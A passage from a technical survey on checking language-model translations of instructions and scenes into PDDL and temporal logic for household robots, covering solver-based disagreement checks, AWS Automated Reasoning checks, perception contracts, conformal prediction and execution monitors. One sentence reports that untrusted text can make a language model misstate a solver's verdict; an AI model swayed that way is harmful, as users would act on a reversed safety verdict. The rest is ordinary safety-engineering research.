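Another approach changes what the model writes. *Unifying Inference-Time Planning Language Generation* (Kagitha, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a dozen designs, including some that use an intermediate language such as a Python version of PDDL. The idea is that models have seen much more Python than PDDL. For temporal rules, *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) uses an intermediate form that converts into LTL with its structure intact. The conversion adds no errors, but the model can still misread the original sentence when it writes the intermediate form.

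In *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, Saraiva and Kirste have the model build the problem through tool calls instead of writing a file. The tools declare an object, an initial fact or a goal, or undo an earlier step. The planning library Unified Planning stores the problem and rejects any call that doesn't fit the domain, such as a fact about an undeclared object. The model receives the updated problem after each change.

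The test covered 2,550 problems about stacking blocks, delivering parcels and driving planetary rovers. With the library, Qwen 3.5 got 0.24% of the problems wrong and GPT-OSS 120B got 0.59% wrong, compared with 7.06% and 5.53% when the same models wrote PDDL directly. The library rejected 1,612 of 92,845 calls, and 43% of the rejected calls would have made the problem inaccurate. By contrast, asking the model to check its own work before solving turned a wrong problem into a right one in only 2.7% of runs.

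These are very good results for such a simple change, though the conditions were favourable. Most of the descriptions followed rigid templates, and the models that wrote PDDL had no library to correct them as they wrote. In the soup kitchen example, the library would immediately reject (on towel) because it lacks a place, but it would accept a problem with no towel declared.

### Finding a case on which two translations differ

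A solver can tell more about meaning when it has two translations to compare. Suppose the household has this rule: "The robot may use the hob only if an adult is home and the window is open or the fan is on." Write a for "an adult is home", w for "the window is open" and f for "the fan is on". Two models might translate the condition as

φ₁ = (a ∧ w) ∨ f
φ₂ = a ∧ (w ∨ f).

Both are well formed, and either could be what the household meant. The solver looks for values of a, w and f that satisfy ¬(φ₁ ↔ φ₂), which means that one formula is true and the other false. If there are none, the formulas are equivalent, however different they look. Here the solver can return this case:

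| Adult home | Window open | Fan on | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | robot may use the hob | robot may not |

A program can turn the case into a question: "No adult is home, the window is shut and the fan is on. May the robot use the hob?" Anyone in the household can answer without knowing logic, and the answer rules out one of the formulas.

*NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) does the same for temporal rules. Several models each write a formula, and a program compiles each one into an automaton, a simple machine that accepts exactly the sequences of states that satisfy the formula. The program then compares the automata to find sequences that one formula allows and another forbids. For the instruction about the wet floor, it would find a sequence like the earlier one, in which the floor gets wet again before the robot goes in.

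In NeuroSTAR, a language model decides which sequences fit the text, and the other models revise their formulas accordingly. This raised accuracy by 8 to 18 percentage points over the previous best system on benchmarks without ambiguous sentences. Two of the datasets originally contained ambiguous sentences, and Saha and colleagues removed 31% of the pairs in those two because a strict and a loose reading gave different formulas. For instance, "First go to A, then proceed to B and stay there" may or may not forbid passing through B on the way to A.

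Having a language model settle the question is convenient, but the text may not contain the answer. Only the household knows whether the fan is enough when no adult is home. Other systems also have a model decide. *FOL-Proof* (2026), a paper on checking translations into logic, describes one called CLOVER, in which a solver finds the cases and a language model judges them.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

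Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues explain how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

First, a language model translates the policy into logical rules and a list of variables, each with a description in English. Experts can then read the rules, correct them and test them on examples. When the chatbot answers a customer, several models independently translate the exchange into a premise P and a conclusion C, using the same variables. The confidence in a pair is

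conf(P, C) = (number of translations that imply P ⇒ C without contradicting P) / (number of translations).

If two of three models translate the conclusion as "entry is not allowed" and the third as "entry is allowed", the two versions have confidence 2/3 and 1/3. By default, the service requires all the translations to agree. If they don't, it returns two of them with a case that satisfies only one, as in the hob example.

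If the translations agree, a solver checks the claim against the policy. In one example, a pensioner with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot answers that this isn't enough. The solver found that the pensioner could get in by buying $15 of park credit for $9 and paying $23.125 in cash, for a total of about $35.34 with tax. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 had both judged the chatbot's answer correct.

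The table gives the results on a test with 1,131 valid answers and 558 others.

| Method | Valid answers approved | Other answers approved | Share of approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations, all must agree | 169 | 10 | 94.4% |
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 judging with extended thinking, no logic | 622 | 49 | 92.7% |

An and colleagues emphasise the service's "soundness" of 99.4%, which they define as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. By this definition, a service that never approved anything would score 100%. Requiring agreement removed 17 wrong approvals but also 148 correct ones, so approvals became only slightly more trustworthy. When a language model judged the answers without using formal logic, its approvals were almost as reliable, and it approved more than three times as many valid answers.

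AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy". On this test, the service's accuracy in the usual sense, the share of answers classified correctly, was 42.4%. A bank may still prefer a checker that rarely approves a wrong answer, even if it withholds approval from 85% of the right ones, but people would probably not accept a household robot that hesitated so often.

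Checking for agreement also misses mistakes that all the models make. If all three leave out the towel, their files are equivalent and the solver finds no difference.

### Choosing the safer reading

Sometimes nobody is available to answer a question. In the hob example, φ₂ implies φ₁, because φ₁ allows every situation that φ₂ allows. A robot that follows φ₂ therefore obeys the rule under either reading, although it may sometimes refuse to cook when cooking was allowed.

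Acar and Goldweber generalize this idea by arranging the candidate formulas in a graph from stronger to weaker. The method starts from a strong formula that a language model judges sufficient and moves to a weaker one only if the model also judges the extra cases acceptable. Between φ₂ and φ₁, the extra cases are exactly those in which the fan is on and no adult is home. Only a wrong acceptance is dangerous, because a wrong rejection leaves the robot with a rule that is stricter than necessary.

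In Acar and Goldweber's expert study, the method chose a safe formula for all 20 security properties, while the most common translation was unsafe for five. Much of the benefit came from asking the model about differences between candidates. When the same model had to judge each candidate as a whole, it made an unsafe choice in 25% of cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%. But on another 152 statements, Acar and Goldweber confirmed that the method made three unsafe choices, and there may be more, because they inspected only the cases that another model had flagged.

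The ordering is less useful when neither formula implies the other, as with the "until" and "always" readings of the wet-floor instruction. In that case, the person who gave the instruction has to say which reading they meant.

### Putting the translation to the user

The system can translate the formula back into words so that the user can check for omissions. If the robot reads back "Warm up the soup", the user may notice that "but don't let it boil" is missing. Some systems automate the comparison. According to *FOL-Proof*, VeriTrans accepts a translation only if the version translated back is similar enough to the original.

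Translating a formula back into English is a poor way to catch ambiguity. The formula ¬kitchen U dry becomes "Stay out of the kitchen until the floor is dry", which is what the user said, so the user will agree with it whichever reading they had in mind. It is better to ask the user about a concrete case, such as "The floor dried, but now it is wet again. May the robot go in?"

The tool nl2spec shows which phrase in the sentence produced each piece of the formula, and the user can correct individual pieces before the model translates the whole sentence again. This tool produced the rise in accuracy from 44.4% to 86.1% that Dantas and colleagues report. The models were from 2023, though, and today's would need less correction. The user also has to understand fragments of temporal logic, which most people who own a kitchen robot can't do.

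Saha and colleagues gave four models the same texts and compared the meanings of their formulas. On a standard benchmark with an average of nine words per instruction, all four agreed 86.7% of the time, so a system that asked a person about every disagreement would ask about one instruction in eight. On sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words, they agreed only 25.0% of the time, so the system would ask about three-quarters of the sections. That is acceptable if a lawyer answers the questions once and many cars then use the rules, but not if a passenger has to answer them.

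The solver's result must also reach the user unchanged. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, found that language models nearly always report a verdict correctly in neutral conditions, but that untrusted text can reverse the conclusion they state. This risk disappears if a program prints the verdict directly.

Whether a user notices the missing towel depends on what the program reads back. A list of the facts in the file ("The soup is on the counter. The robot's hand is empty.") contains nothing false, and a user in a hurry will approve it. But a program can work out what the plan needs to be absent, because the preconditions of the plan's actions include it. Before switching on the hob, it could display "There is nothing on the hob except the soup", and anyone who can see the towel will know this is wrong.

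## Which guarantees carry over from the verification of learned perception?

The checks described so far look for mistakes in one file at a time. Researchers who verified cars, drones and rescue robots wanted guarantees they could establish in advance, covering everything the system might perceive. At least four of their methods are worth trying on a language model.

### Trying every set of beliefs

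Dennis and colleagues verified their search-and-rescue robot's program without modeling the rubble or the camera. Whenever the program requested a perception, the test environment chose at random whether the robot saw a human, and the model checker later went back and tried the other option. Anything proved this way holds for any sensor, including a broken one. For example, they proved that on a three-by-three grid, a robot that never believes it sees a human will eventually believe it has visited all nine squares.

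Assumptions about the world are added afterwards, as separate premises. If the program satisfies φ whatever it perceives, the world satisfies ψ, and φ ∧ ψ implies ξ, then the whole system satisfies ξ. Dennis and colleagues used this rule to reason about two robots working together, one that searches and one that lifts rubble. They checked each robot alone and added the premise that every message from the searcher reaches the lifter. Together, these imply that whenever the searcher believes it has found somebody, the lifter will eventually believe that the person is free. If the radio is unreliable, only the premise about messages fails, and nobody has to repeat the two checks.

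As in the kitchen example, each yes-or-no belief doubles the number of possible sets, so ten beliefs give 1,024. Five blocks described by "on", "ontable" and "clear" give 20 + 5 + 5 = 30 facts, since a block can't be on itself. Thirty facts give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible sets.

Nearly all of those sets are invalid. When the robot's hand is empty, five blocks can be stacked in only 501 ways, and the other sets have blocks in two places at once or nowhere. A translator can still produce an invalid set, as the models tested by He and colleagues did when they described a block on the table with nothing on top of it but omitted the fact that it was clear. An engineer can
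 put a small program between the translator and the planner to reject any file that doesn't match one of the 501 arrangements. The model checker then only has to try 501 starting points. The result holds for any language model, including future ones, because it doesn't depend on where the facts come from.

When a planner is checked, this method is most useful for the code around it. VAL already tests every plan against its file, so we can know that the plans obey the rules without trying all the files in advance. VAL doesn't cover what the robot does when no plan exists, or when a new photograph contradicts the file halfway through the plan. The thruster breaking a second time was one of the cases VAL didn't cover.

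All of this requires a fixed vocabulary and a fixed list of objects. A sixth block raises the number of facts to 42 and the number of sets of facts to about 4.4 trillion, though only 4,051 of those sets describe possible arrangements. If the translator can name any number of objects, no list is complete, and only a general proof like the one for the lunar rover is enough.

The method also fails if the translator writes the goal, which Dennis and colleagues wrote themselves for the rescue robot. Even a simple goal can require each of the 30 facts to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, which makes 3³⁰, or about 206 trillion, possible goals, too many to check. Even if a faster computer could check them all, a proof that the robot pursues its goal is worth much less when the goal may be wrong.

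### How wrong may perception be?

A car that keeps to its lane does not need to know its exact position. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, proposed writing down how much error the rest of the system can absorb. They start from an invariant, a condition such as "the car is within its lane" that holds at the start and that every step preserves as long as perception is perfect. Let p be the true position and q the network's estimate of it. A perception contract is a condition C(p, q) with this property:

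If the invariant holds and C(p, q) is true, then the invariant still holds after the controller has acted on q.

Astorga and colleagues prove that the car stays safe if every estimate satisfies C and the engineers' model of the road covers everything the real road does. The permitted error depends on the car's position and heading. A car in the middle of its lane and pointing straight ahead can tolerate a worse estimate than one at the edge. The boundaries of the permitted error are so complicated that Astorga and colleagues doubt people could write them down, so a program learns them from labelled images.

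The choice of invariant matters too. One candidate required every step to bring the car closer to the centre line. No network could reliably do this, because when the car is almost on the line, a tiny error puts it on the wrong side. Applying the condition only to cars some distance from the line solved the problem.

According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), contracts built from data have supported rigorous proofs that a car does not leave its lane. These proofs depend on the assumption that the perception network satisfies the contract. Nobody can prove that assumption, because there is no formal description of which images correspond to which positions.

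Engineers therefore have to sample. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, did this for an aircraft that lands by camera from 2,300 metres out and for a racing drone that flies through gates. If a share r of n random samples satisfies the contract, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share is at least

r − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

By this formula, it takes about 34,500 samples to be 99.9% sure that the true share is no more than one percentage point below the measured one. For a tenth of a point, it takes about 3.5 million, or only about 6,900 by a sharper formula if every sample satisfies the contract. When the aircraft could not meet its requirement in all conditions, a program narrowed the conditions until the aircraft could meet it or the program found a counterexample. A low sun was one condition that could make the landing unsafe.

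A contract for a translator would need a measure of error, but unlike position, a problem file has no obvious one. Counting wrong facts doesn't show how serious the errors are. The file without the towel gets 83% of the facts right and leads to a fire, whereas a file that puts every spoon in the wrong drawer is harmless. Counting wrong symbols in a formula has the same problem, since G ¬kitchen (never be in the kitchen) and F ¬kitchen (be outside it at least once) differ by only one symbol.

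But the definition used by Astorga and colleagues doesn't mention distance. An estimate is acceptable if acting on it is safe, and this makes sense for a file as well. For the hob, two conditions are enough:

- Every flammable item that is really on the hob appears in the file, both as flammable and as on the hob.
- The file marks every other flammable item that it lists as flammable.

Suppose a file meets both conditions, the robot's actions have only their declared effects, and nobody else touches the hob. Then at every step of the plan, the robot's model of the world lists every flammable item that is on the hob. VAL establishes that the model lists none when the robot switches the hob on, so none are there. If the file lists a towel that doesn't exist, the robot wastes time, but the file doesn't violate the contract. The contract rightly rules out a file that lists only one of two towels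 on the hob, because the robot would remove one and set fire to the other.

Testers can ignore every error that the contract allows and measure how often the translator violates the contract. This is a much better use of labelled photographs than calculating an overall accuracy score.

For a goal or a temporal rule, let φ be what the person meant and ψ the translation. The natural contract is that ψ implies φ, so the translation allows only behaviour that the person would have allowed. Acar and Goldweber use the same ordering to choose the safer reading. This contract protects people from a robot that does something forbidden, but not from one that does nothing, since a formula that no plan can satisfy implies every other formula.

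Testing such a contract takes a lot of work. The car's testers can get its true position from extra sensors, and a person or a simulator can report what is actually on a hob, but only the speaker knows what an instruction meant.

If the translator also writes the domain file, the contract has no independent basis. The two conditions for the hob come from the rule about flammable items. If the translator leaves out that rule, a program that derives the contract from the file will treat missing towels as harmless. People therefore have to write at least the safety conditions themselves.

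### Error rates in a Markov chain

Some perception errors will violate any useful contract, and then the best available guarantee is a probability. In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) put a classifier's measured error rates into a Markov chain, a model of a system that moves between states with given probabilities. Their method, DeepDECS, then searches for controllers that meet stated limits.

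In one example, a mobile robot at a waypoint has to decide whether to go on or wait. Another moving agent is nearby 80% of the time, and when it is, going on would lead to a collision 25% of the time. A neural network reports either "collision course" or "clear". If the robot waits, it looks again. The robot must have at least a 90% chance of avoiding a collision, without taking longer than necessary.

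On 49,000 test cases, the network missed 533 of 5,621 collision courses (9.5%) and raised a false alarm in 22% of the other cases. Calinescu and colleagues also check at runtime whether the network's recalibrated confidence reaches 80%. Only 0.7% of the "clear" reports that passed this check were wrong, compared with 4.0% of those that failed it.

These figures are enough to compare some simple controllers by hand. Suppose the robot proceeds whenever the network reports "clear" or no other agent is nearby. Each look leads to a collision with probability 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.095 ≈ 0.019, and to a safe departure with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.776 ≈ 0.666. Otherwise the robot waits and the process restarts, so the probability that it eventually collides is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.666) ≈ 2.8%.

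| When another agent is nearby, the robot goes on | Probability of a collision | Average number of waits |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 20% | 0 |
| After any "clear" report | 2.8% | 0.46 |
| Only after a "clear" report that passed the confidence check | 1.2% | 0.81 |

DeepDECS automates this kind of calculation for larger models and finds the best trade-offs between safety and time. Calinescu and colleagues also prove that no controller with learned perception can meet a requirement that is impossible to meet even with perfect perception. Likewise, if a kitchen robot's design misses its target even with a perfect translator, a better language model will not make it meet that target.

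The method transfers to a translator if engineers ask a narrow enough question. Two error rates describe a classifier with two outputs, but a translator's full error table for five blocks would have 501 rows, one for each true arrangement, and about a billion columns. For the hob, engineers need only measure how often the translator reports a clear hob when something flammable is on it, and how often it reports something flammable when the hob is clear. Agreement between several translations could replace the confidence check, with separate error rates for scenes where they agree and scenes where they don't. The rest of the calculation is the same as for a classifier.

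The error rates are valid only for conditions like those of the test. If somebody rewords the prompt, moves the robot to another kitchen or installs a new version of the model, the Markov chain will still contain the old rates. In the warehouse example, a robot that trusts every "clear" report meets the 90% limit as long as the network misses fewer than about 37% of collision courses. Error rates can be higher than that in some conditions. TaxiNet, for example, got 46% of dark images wrong.

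*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* addresses such changes by using a separate error model for each environmental condition. The system in *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) remeasures the network's uncertainty after an update and computes a new controller from the result. Both methods need labelled data for the new conditions, and a translator has many. Three prompts, four models and five kinds of kitchen make 60 combinations. Showing with 95% confidence that a translator misses fewer than 1% of towels takes about 300 scenes that contain a towel, with no misses in any of them, so testing all 60 combinations would take about 18,000 scenes.

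When Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues analysed a plane that taxis by camera, they started from the safety requirement and derived the weakest assumption about perception that would satisfy it. They did this without looking at any particular network, as Li and colleagues describe in their study of landing. The method suits language models well because the assumption still applies when the model is updated, even though error rates measured on the old version do not.

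Repeated errors can also invalidate the calculation. In the warehouse model, the network's errors are independent from one look to the next. That may be reasonable when the other agent keeps moving, but a towel stays still, and a translator that misses it in one photograph will probably miss it in the next. A Markov chain can represent towels that the translator never notices, but someone has to measure how common they are.

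### Prediction sets for temporal rules

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a model's unreliable confidence to build a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to translate instructions into LTL. The user picks a target, such as 95% correct translations. The main model is GPT-4o, and the second is DeepSeek v3.

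The system builds the formula one piece at a time, where a piece is an operator or a proposition. For each piece, it does the following:

1. It gives the main model the instruction, the robot's skills and the formula so far, and requests the next piece ten times.
2. It discards answers that break the format, merges answers that mean the same thing and calculates how often each remaining answer occurred.
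3. It puts every answer whose frequency reaches a threshold into a prediction set.
4. If the set has one member, that becomes the next piece.
5. If the set has several members, the second model goes through the same steps, and the system keeps only the answers in both sets. If one is left, it becomes the next piece. If several are left, the user chooses.
6. If no answer is left, or the user sees that none of those left is right, the translation stops and counts as a failure.

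For example, the instruction might be "Pick up the red box and place it in storage", with "F (" as the formula so far. Sundarsingh and colleagues illustrate this step with five answers instead of ten. Two are "pick up the red box", one is "pick up the red package", one "pick up the green bottle" and one malformed. The system drops the malformed answer and merges the package with the box, so the red box has 75% of the remaining answers and the green bottle 25%. At a threshold of 30%, the set contains only the red box, but at 20% it contains both, and the system consults the second model.

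The threshold comes from calibration. Sundarsingh and colleagues take 200 instructions with known formulas and go through each formula piece by piece. They score each instruction by taking the lowest frequency that either model gave to the right answer at any step and subtracting it from 1, so a higher score means the models did worse at their worst step. For a target of 95%, they sort the 200 scores and take the 191st smallest, because 0.95 × 201, rounded up, is 191. If that score is 0.7, the threshold is 1 − 0.7 = 30%.

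Why does this work? If a new instruction comes from the same source as the 200, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. It is therefore among the lowest 191 with a probability of at least 191/201, or just over 95%. In that case the right answer reaches the threshold at every step. Scoring the worst step is important, because a separate 99% guarantee for each of 12 pieces would allow the probability for the whole formula to fall to about 89%. The result is

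P(the formula means what the instruction means) ≥ 1 − α,

where 1 − α is the target. It also requires a user who picks the right answer whenever it is among the choices.

Sundarsingh and colleagues tested the system on delivery errands like those used for calibration. Then, without changing the calibration data, they tested the system on unfamiliar kinds of instructions, about sending messages, greeting people and exploring a map.

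| Target | Correct, familiar kinds | Needed the user, familiar kinds | Correct, unfamiliar kinds | Needed the user, unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

On familiar instructions, the results match the targets about as closely as ten rounds of 20 test instructions can show. The second model helps a lot, since without it the system needed the user's help with 30% to 36.5% of formulas. In a separate comparison, taking GPT-4o's most frequent answer at each step gave 87.4% correct formulas.

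The guarantee fails on unfamiliar instructions, often without any warning to the user. With a target of 99%, the system got 15.5% of the formulas wrong, more than 15 times the permitted rate, but asked the user for help with only 6%. In most of these failures, the right answer was missing from one or both models' sets. The system can't distinguish a set containing only a wrong answer from one containing only the right answer. Sundarsingh and colleagues call the performance reasonable given how different the instructions were. That is fair for the translation, but the system asked for help too rarely, because a household would want a robot to ask many more questions when it can't reliably interpret instructions.

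Even on familiar instructions, the guarantee holds only on average. About a fifth of the errands in the dataset are hard, with five or more propositions. If all the errors fell on those, a system that was right 95% of the time overall would still get about a quarter of the hard errands wrong.

The guarantee also counts all errors equally, however serious they are. Many of the observed errors were misplaced brackets. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o wrote F (monument ∧ photo) ∧ G monument instead of F (monument ∧ photo ∧ G monument). The wrong formula requires the robot to be at the monument from the start. It implies the right one, so it satisfies the contract for formulas, and a robot that starts anywhere else will find no plan. A misplaced bracket that weakened a safety rule would also count as one error.

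Sundarsingh and colleagues assign each ambiguous instruction one correct reading. In one example, the robot must stay out of region 5 until it reaches street 4, "while" taking a pass from a house to an office. This can mean that the delivery starts only after the robot reaches street 4, or that the two tasks are independent. The researchers chose the second reading and count the first as an error. They acknowledge that the guarantee may weaken if a different person uses the robot and phrases instructions differently from those in the calibration data. For the rule about the wet floor, the system would learn whichever reading the writer of the 200 formulas preferred.

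The method could be applied to facts about a scene, but omissions would cause trouble. If the right answer never appears among a model's ten samples, its frequency is zero and its score is 1. With a 95% target, ten such cases among the 200 are enough to lower the frequency threshold to zero, so the prediction set contains every possible answer. This failure would be obvious during calibration, and a translator that often overlooks towels would correctly get no usable guarantee.

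### What a safety engineer would accept

A guarantee of 95% or 99% is high for a translation but far below the standards of safety engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that a catastrophic failure in an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion hours, or around 115,000 years. Testing alone can't establish this, because a system that has run for n hours without failing, and about which nothing else is known, has only about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing.

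Aircraft makers can forecast more failure-free hours than they have observed because they start with good reasons to believe that the system has no faults. They set out these reasons in an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about the system to evidence. If they are 95% confident beforehand that the system has no faults, n hours without a failure support a forecast of about 10n more. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this tenfold forecast may not be justified for learned components, because nobody understands in enough detail why they work.

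A kitchen robot doesn't have to be as safe as an airliner, so testing alone could provide more of the evidence that it is safe enough. A thousand robots that each cook one meal a day produce 10,000 meals in ten days. If no robot starts a fire in that time, the chance that the next 10,000 meals will also be free of fires is about 50%. Reaching a million meals would take the same robots almost three years. By then the manufacturer will probably have replaced the language model, and tests of the old model would provide little evidence about the new one.

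An assurance case for perception would first have to state what the system's picture of the world must contain, how accurate it must be and which inaccuracies can cause harm. Bloomfield and Rushby find that typical learned perception systems have none of this. The contract for the hob is a start because it states which errors are dangerous, but it also has to require the translator to keep the same name for each object. A translator that writes "towel" for one photograph and "cloth" for the next could confuse a planner, even if both words are accurate. An Uber test car had a similar problem before a fatal collision in 2018. Its sensors detected a woman pushing a bicycle 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, as "other", as a bicycle and as unknown, and with each change it lost track of where she was heading.

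In their shorter paper, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that language models have no model of the world and are therefore "completely unpredictable". That is too strong for current translators, which are quite predictable on familiar instructions. Bloomfield and Rushby also hope for language models that produce explicit world models which other programs can check. A problem file is a small world model of this kind. Programs can check whether it is consistent and what follows from it, but showing that it is accurate still requires outside evidence.

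They also suggest changing the task so that less depends on perception. An autonomous shuttle bus that runs on its own track doesn't need to recognise every cyclist. A household could likewise give the robot its own hob in a closed cabinet where nobody leaves towels.

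## Can errors be contained while the plan runs?

A robot gets new evidence with every action. If its gripper closes on nothing where the soup should be according to the file, either the file is wrong or the kitchen has changed. An execution monitor is a program that uses such evidence to check preconditions before each action and effects afterwards, like the loop in ViPlan. If a check fails, the planner computes a new plan.

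### Questions before and after each action

*DKPROMPT* (Zhang, Altaweel and colleagues, 2024) generates these checks from the domain file. A template turns each precondition or effect into a question, such as "Is cup inside cabinet?", and GPT-4 answers "yes", "no" or "skip" from the robot's camera image. Suppose the robot tries to open a cabinet and the door sticks halfway. Before the robot reaches for the cup, GPT-4 answers that the cabinet isn't open. The program changes open(cabinet) to closed(cabinet) in its recorded state, and the new plan starts by opening the cabinet again. If GPT-4 answers "skip", the program leaves the recorded state unchanged.

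The method was tested in a simulated home where actions often fail. For example, a grasped object may drop to the floor, or a tap may not open. The table shows the share of trials in which the robot finished the chore.

| What the monitor checks | Boil water | Bring in bottles | Heat a pie | Halve an egg | Store firewood | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditions and effects | 66.7% | 90.0% | 60.9% | 75.0% | 40.0% | 66.5% |
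| Effects only | 50.0% | 93.8% | 26.7% | 66.7% | 28.0% | 53.0% |
| Preconditions only | 17.6% | 75.0% | 35.0% | 55.0% | 20.0% | 41.5% |

Specific questions also worked better than general ones such as "Did the robot successfully open the cabinet?"

Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 performed worst when it planned by itself. Merler and colleagues object that the comparison was unequal, because DKPrompt could replan after a mismatch while the direct planner had to stick to its first plan. When they let both systems replan in ViPlan, direct planning did better on the household tasks. DKPrompt also beat the same symbolic planner running without feedback, which is better evidence for monitoring.

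The monitor does not check everything. The simulator supplies the correct answer for whether the hand is empty, what it holds and whether something is hot. The monitor assumes that facts it cannot perceive are true, including that an appliance is turned on. A kitchen robot that did this would not notice that the hob had failed to switch on, and it could start a fire if it also assumed that a hob was off.

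### When the arms cannot carry out the plan

A plan can be valid in PDDL and still be impossible for the robot's arms to carry out. *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (Siburian, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with ViLaIn-TAMP, which extends ViLaIn to a robot with two arms. After the symbolic planner has chosen the actions, a motion planner looks for movements that avoid collisions. If it finds none, the translator receives a description of the failed action, the arm involved and what was in the way. The translator then revises the problem file, up to three times.

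In one example, one arm has to pick up a knife while the other holds a cucumber on the board, and the two arms would collide. GPT-4o can respond by adding the fact that the first arm can't reach the knife in its holder, which makes the planner assign the arms differently.

This correction raised the system's average success rate over five cooking tasks from 45% to about 77%. The corrected rates were 92% for moving an object, 90% for slicing food, 80% for slicing and serving, 84% for clearing an obstacle with two arms and 40% for clearing one with a single arm. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised the uncorrected average to 55%, so some of the errors the loop fixes are careless mistakes in the PDDL.

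All of these corrections happen before the robot moves, but they draw on geometric evidence that VAL lacks, since VAL checks only the file. On the real robot, Siburian and colleagues also replan between groups of movements if necessary, because slicing pushes food around. The most common failure was that slicing left objects in positions the robot couldn't recover from.

The loop carries the risk described earlier, that a model may keep changing its description until the planner finds a plan. Some changes are riskier than others. Adding "this arm can't reach the knife" removes an option from the planner, while deleting (flammable towel) adds one. A program could automatically accept edits that only remove options and require new evidence for any edit that adds them.

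Would the motion planner find the missing towel? Two of the five tasks do involve an object that blocks the place where another should go, which is much like a towel on a hob. However, the method assumes that the robot has models of the objects around it. If the detector never reports the towel, the motion planner has nothing to collide with. (The detector, a small Qwen model, often misidentified things, for instance taking an apple for a tomato.)

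### Objects that the robot has not seen yet

The closed-world assumption causes a different problem when the soup is in a cupboard. The translator can't say where it is, so for the planner it is nowhere and no plan exists. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *MemPlan*, solve this for games in which the player reads descriptions of rooms and types commands. The domain file stays fixed, and a program rebuilds the problem file at every step:

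1. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model turns the latest text into facts. The program discards any that don't fit the domain file.
2. If the goal needs an object that the player hasn't found, the program adds a placeholder for it and a list of places where it might be.
3. Each place gets a cost for looking there. If s is its relevance to the goal, from 0 to 1, the cost is based on 1 + 10 · max(0, 0.5 − s). A fridge with s = 0.6 costs 1 and a wardrobe with s = 0.2 costs 4, so the planner tends to try the fridge first.
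4. The planner computes a plan, but the player carries out only its first action before the cycle starts again.
5. If a search finds nothing, the program excludes that place from later plans.

MemPlan completed all 134 household tasks in a game called ALFWorld, in 6.9 steps on average. GPT-5.1 without a planner completed 98.5% in 10.9 steps, so MemPlan's advantage there was mostly in using fewer steps. The gap was wider in a cooking game where actions take time to have an effect (41.3% for MemPlan against 24.7%).

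On seven tasks from another game, removing the record of failed searches lowered the average score from 1.00 to 0.64, and the player repeated about 12 useless checks per run. Removing the placeholders lowered the score to 0.27. Song and Hoehndorf acknowledge that the record can also do harm. If the model misreads a reply as "not found", the program rules out a place where the object may be.

MemPlan would help the robot that kept planning to fetch a bowl it couldn't see. It would not help with the towel, because it creates placeholders only for things the goal requires, and a robot warming soup has no reason to search for a towel.

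### When the monitor makes the translator's mistake

The main objection to monitoring is that the monitor often gets its facts from the same model that wrote the file. Let q be the probability that the translator misses a towel on the hob, and r the probability that the monitor then misses it too. The robot switches on the hob with the towel there with probability

P(both miss) = q · r.

If the translator misses 10% of the time (q = 10%) and the monitor's errors are independent, the monitor would repeat 10% of those misses (r = 10%), giving a combined rate of 1%. If the monitor instead repeats nine in ten of the translator's misses, the combined rate is 9%, barely better than the translator alone. Errors are correlated even between different models, and here the translator and monitor use the same model on the same hob. The robots in ViPlan that kept repeating illegal actions had this problem.

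If the monitor wrote its questions the way DKPrompt does, r would be 100% for a towel that isn't in the file. DKPrompt builds its questions from the preconditions and the listed objects, so it would ask whether the soup is flammable but never ask about a towel. At a minimum, the monitor should ask the model an open question, such as "What is on the hob?", before the hob is switched on.

An independent sensor can lower r much further. Suppose there is a scale under the hob. Before the robot puts the soup down, the file implies that the hob is empty, but the scale shows 100 grams. The scale can't distinguish a towel from a spoon, but either one contradicts the file. This check is easier before the pan is on the hob, because afterwards the robot would need to know the exact weight of the pan and the soup. Before the pan is there, a thermal camera would be useless because the towel is as cold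 as the hob. An ordinary program should compare any sensor's reading with the file, because a language model might explain the 100 grams away.

Physical feedback from failed actions is good at exposing a different group of errors. When Zhang and colleagues ran DKPrompt on a real robot, a container slipped from the gripper, the check before the next action revealed it, and the robot fetched another. But a hob with a towel on it still switches on, and the first physical sign of the mistake is smoke. DKPrompt's simulator and ViPlan's both hide this difference by blocking illegal actions. If the robot is programmed to measure when the pan makes contact as it is put down, it might get an earlier hint, because the pan would touch something a centimetre too soon. An engineer can also make the dangerous action fail by wiring the hob so that it gets no power while the scale's reading doesn't match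 the file.

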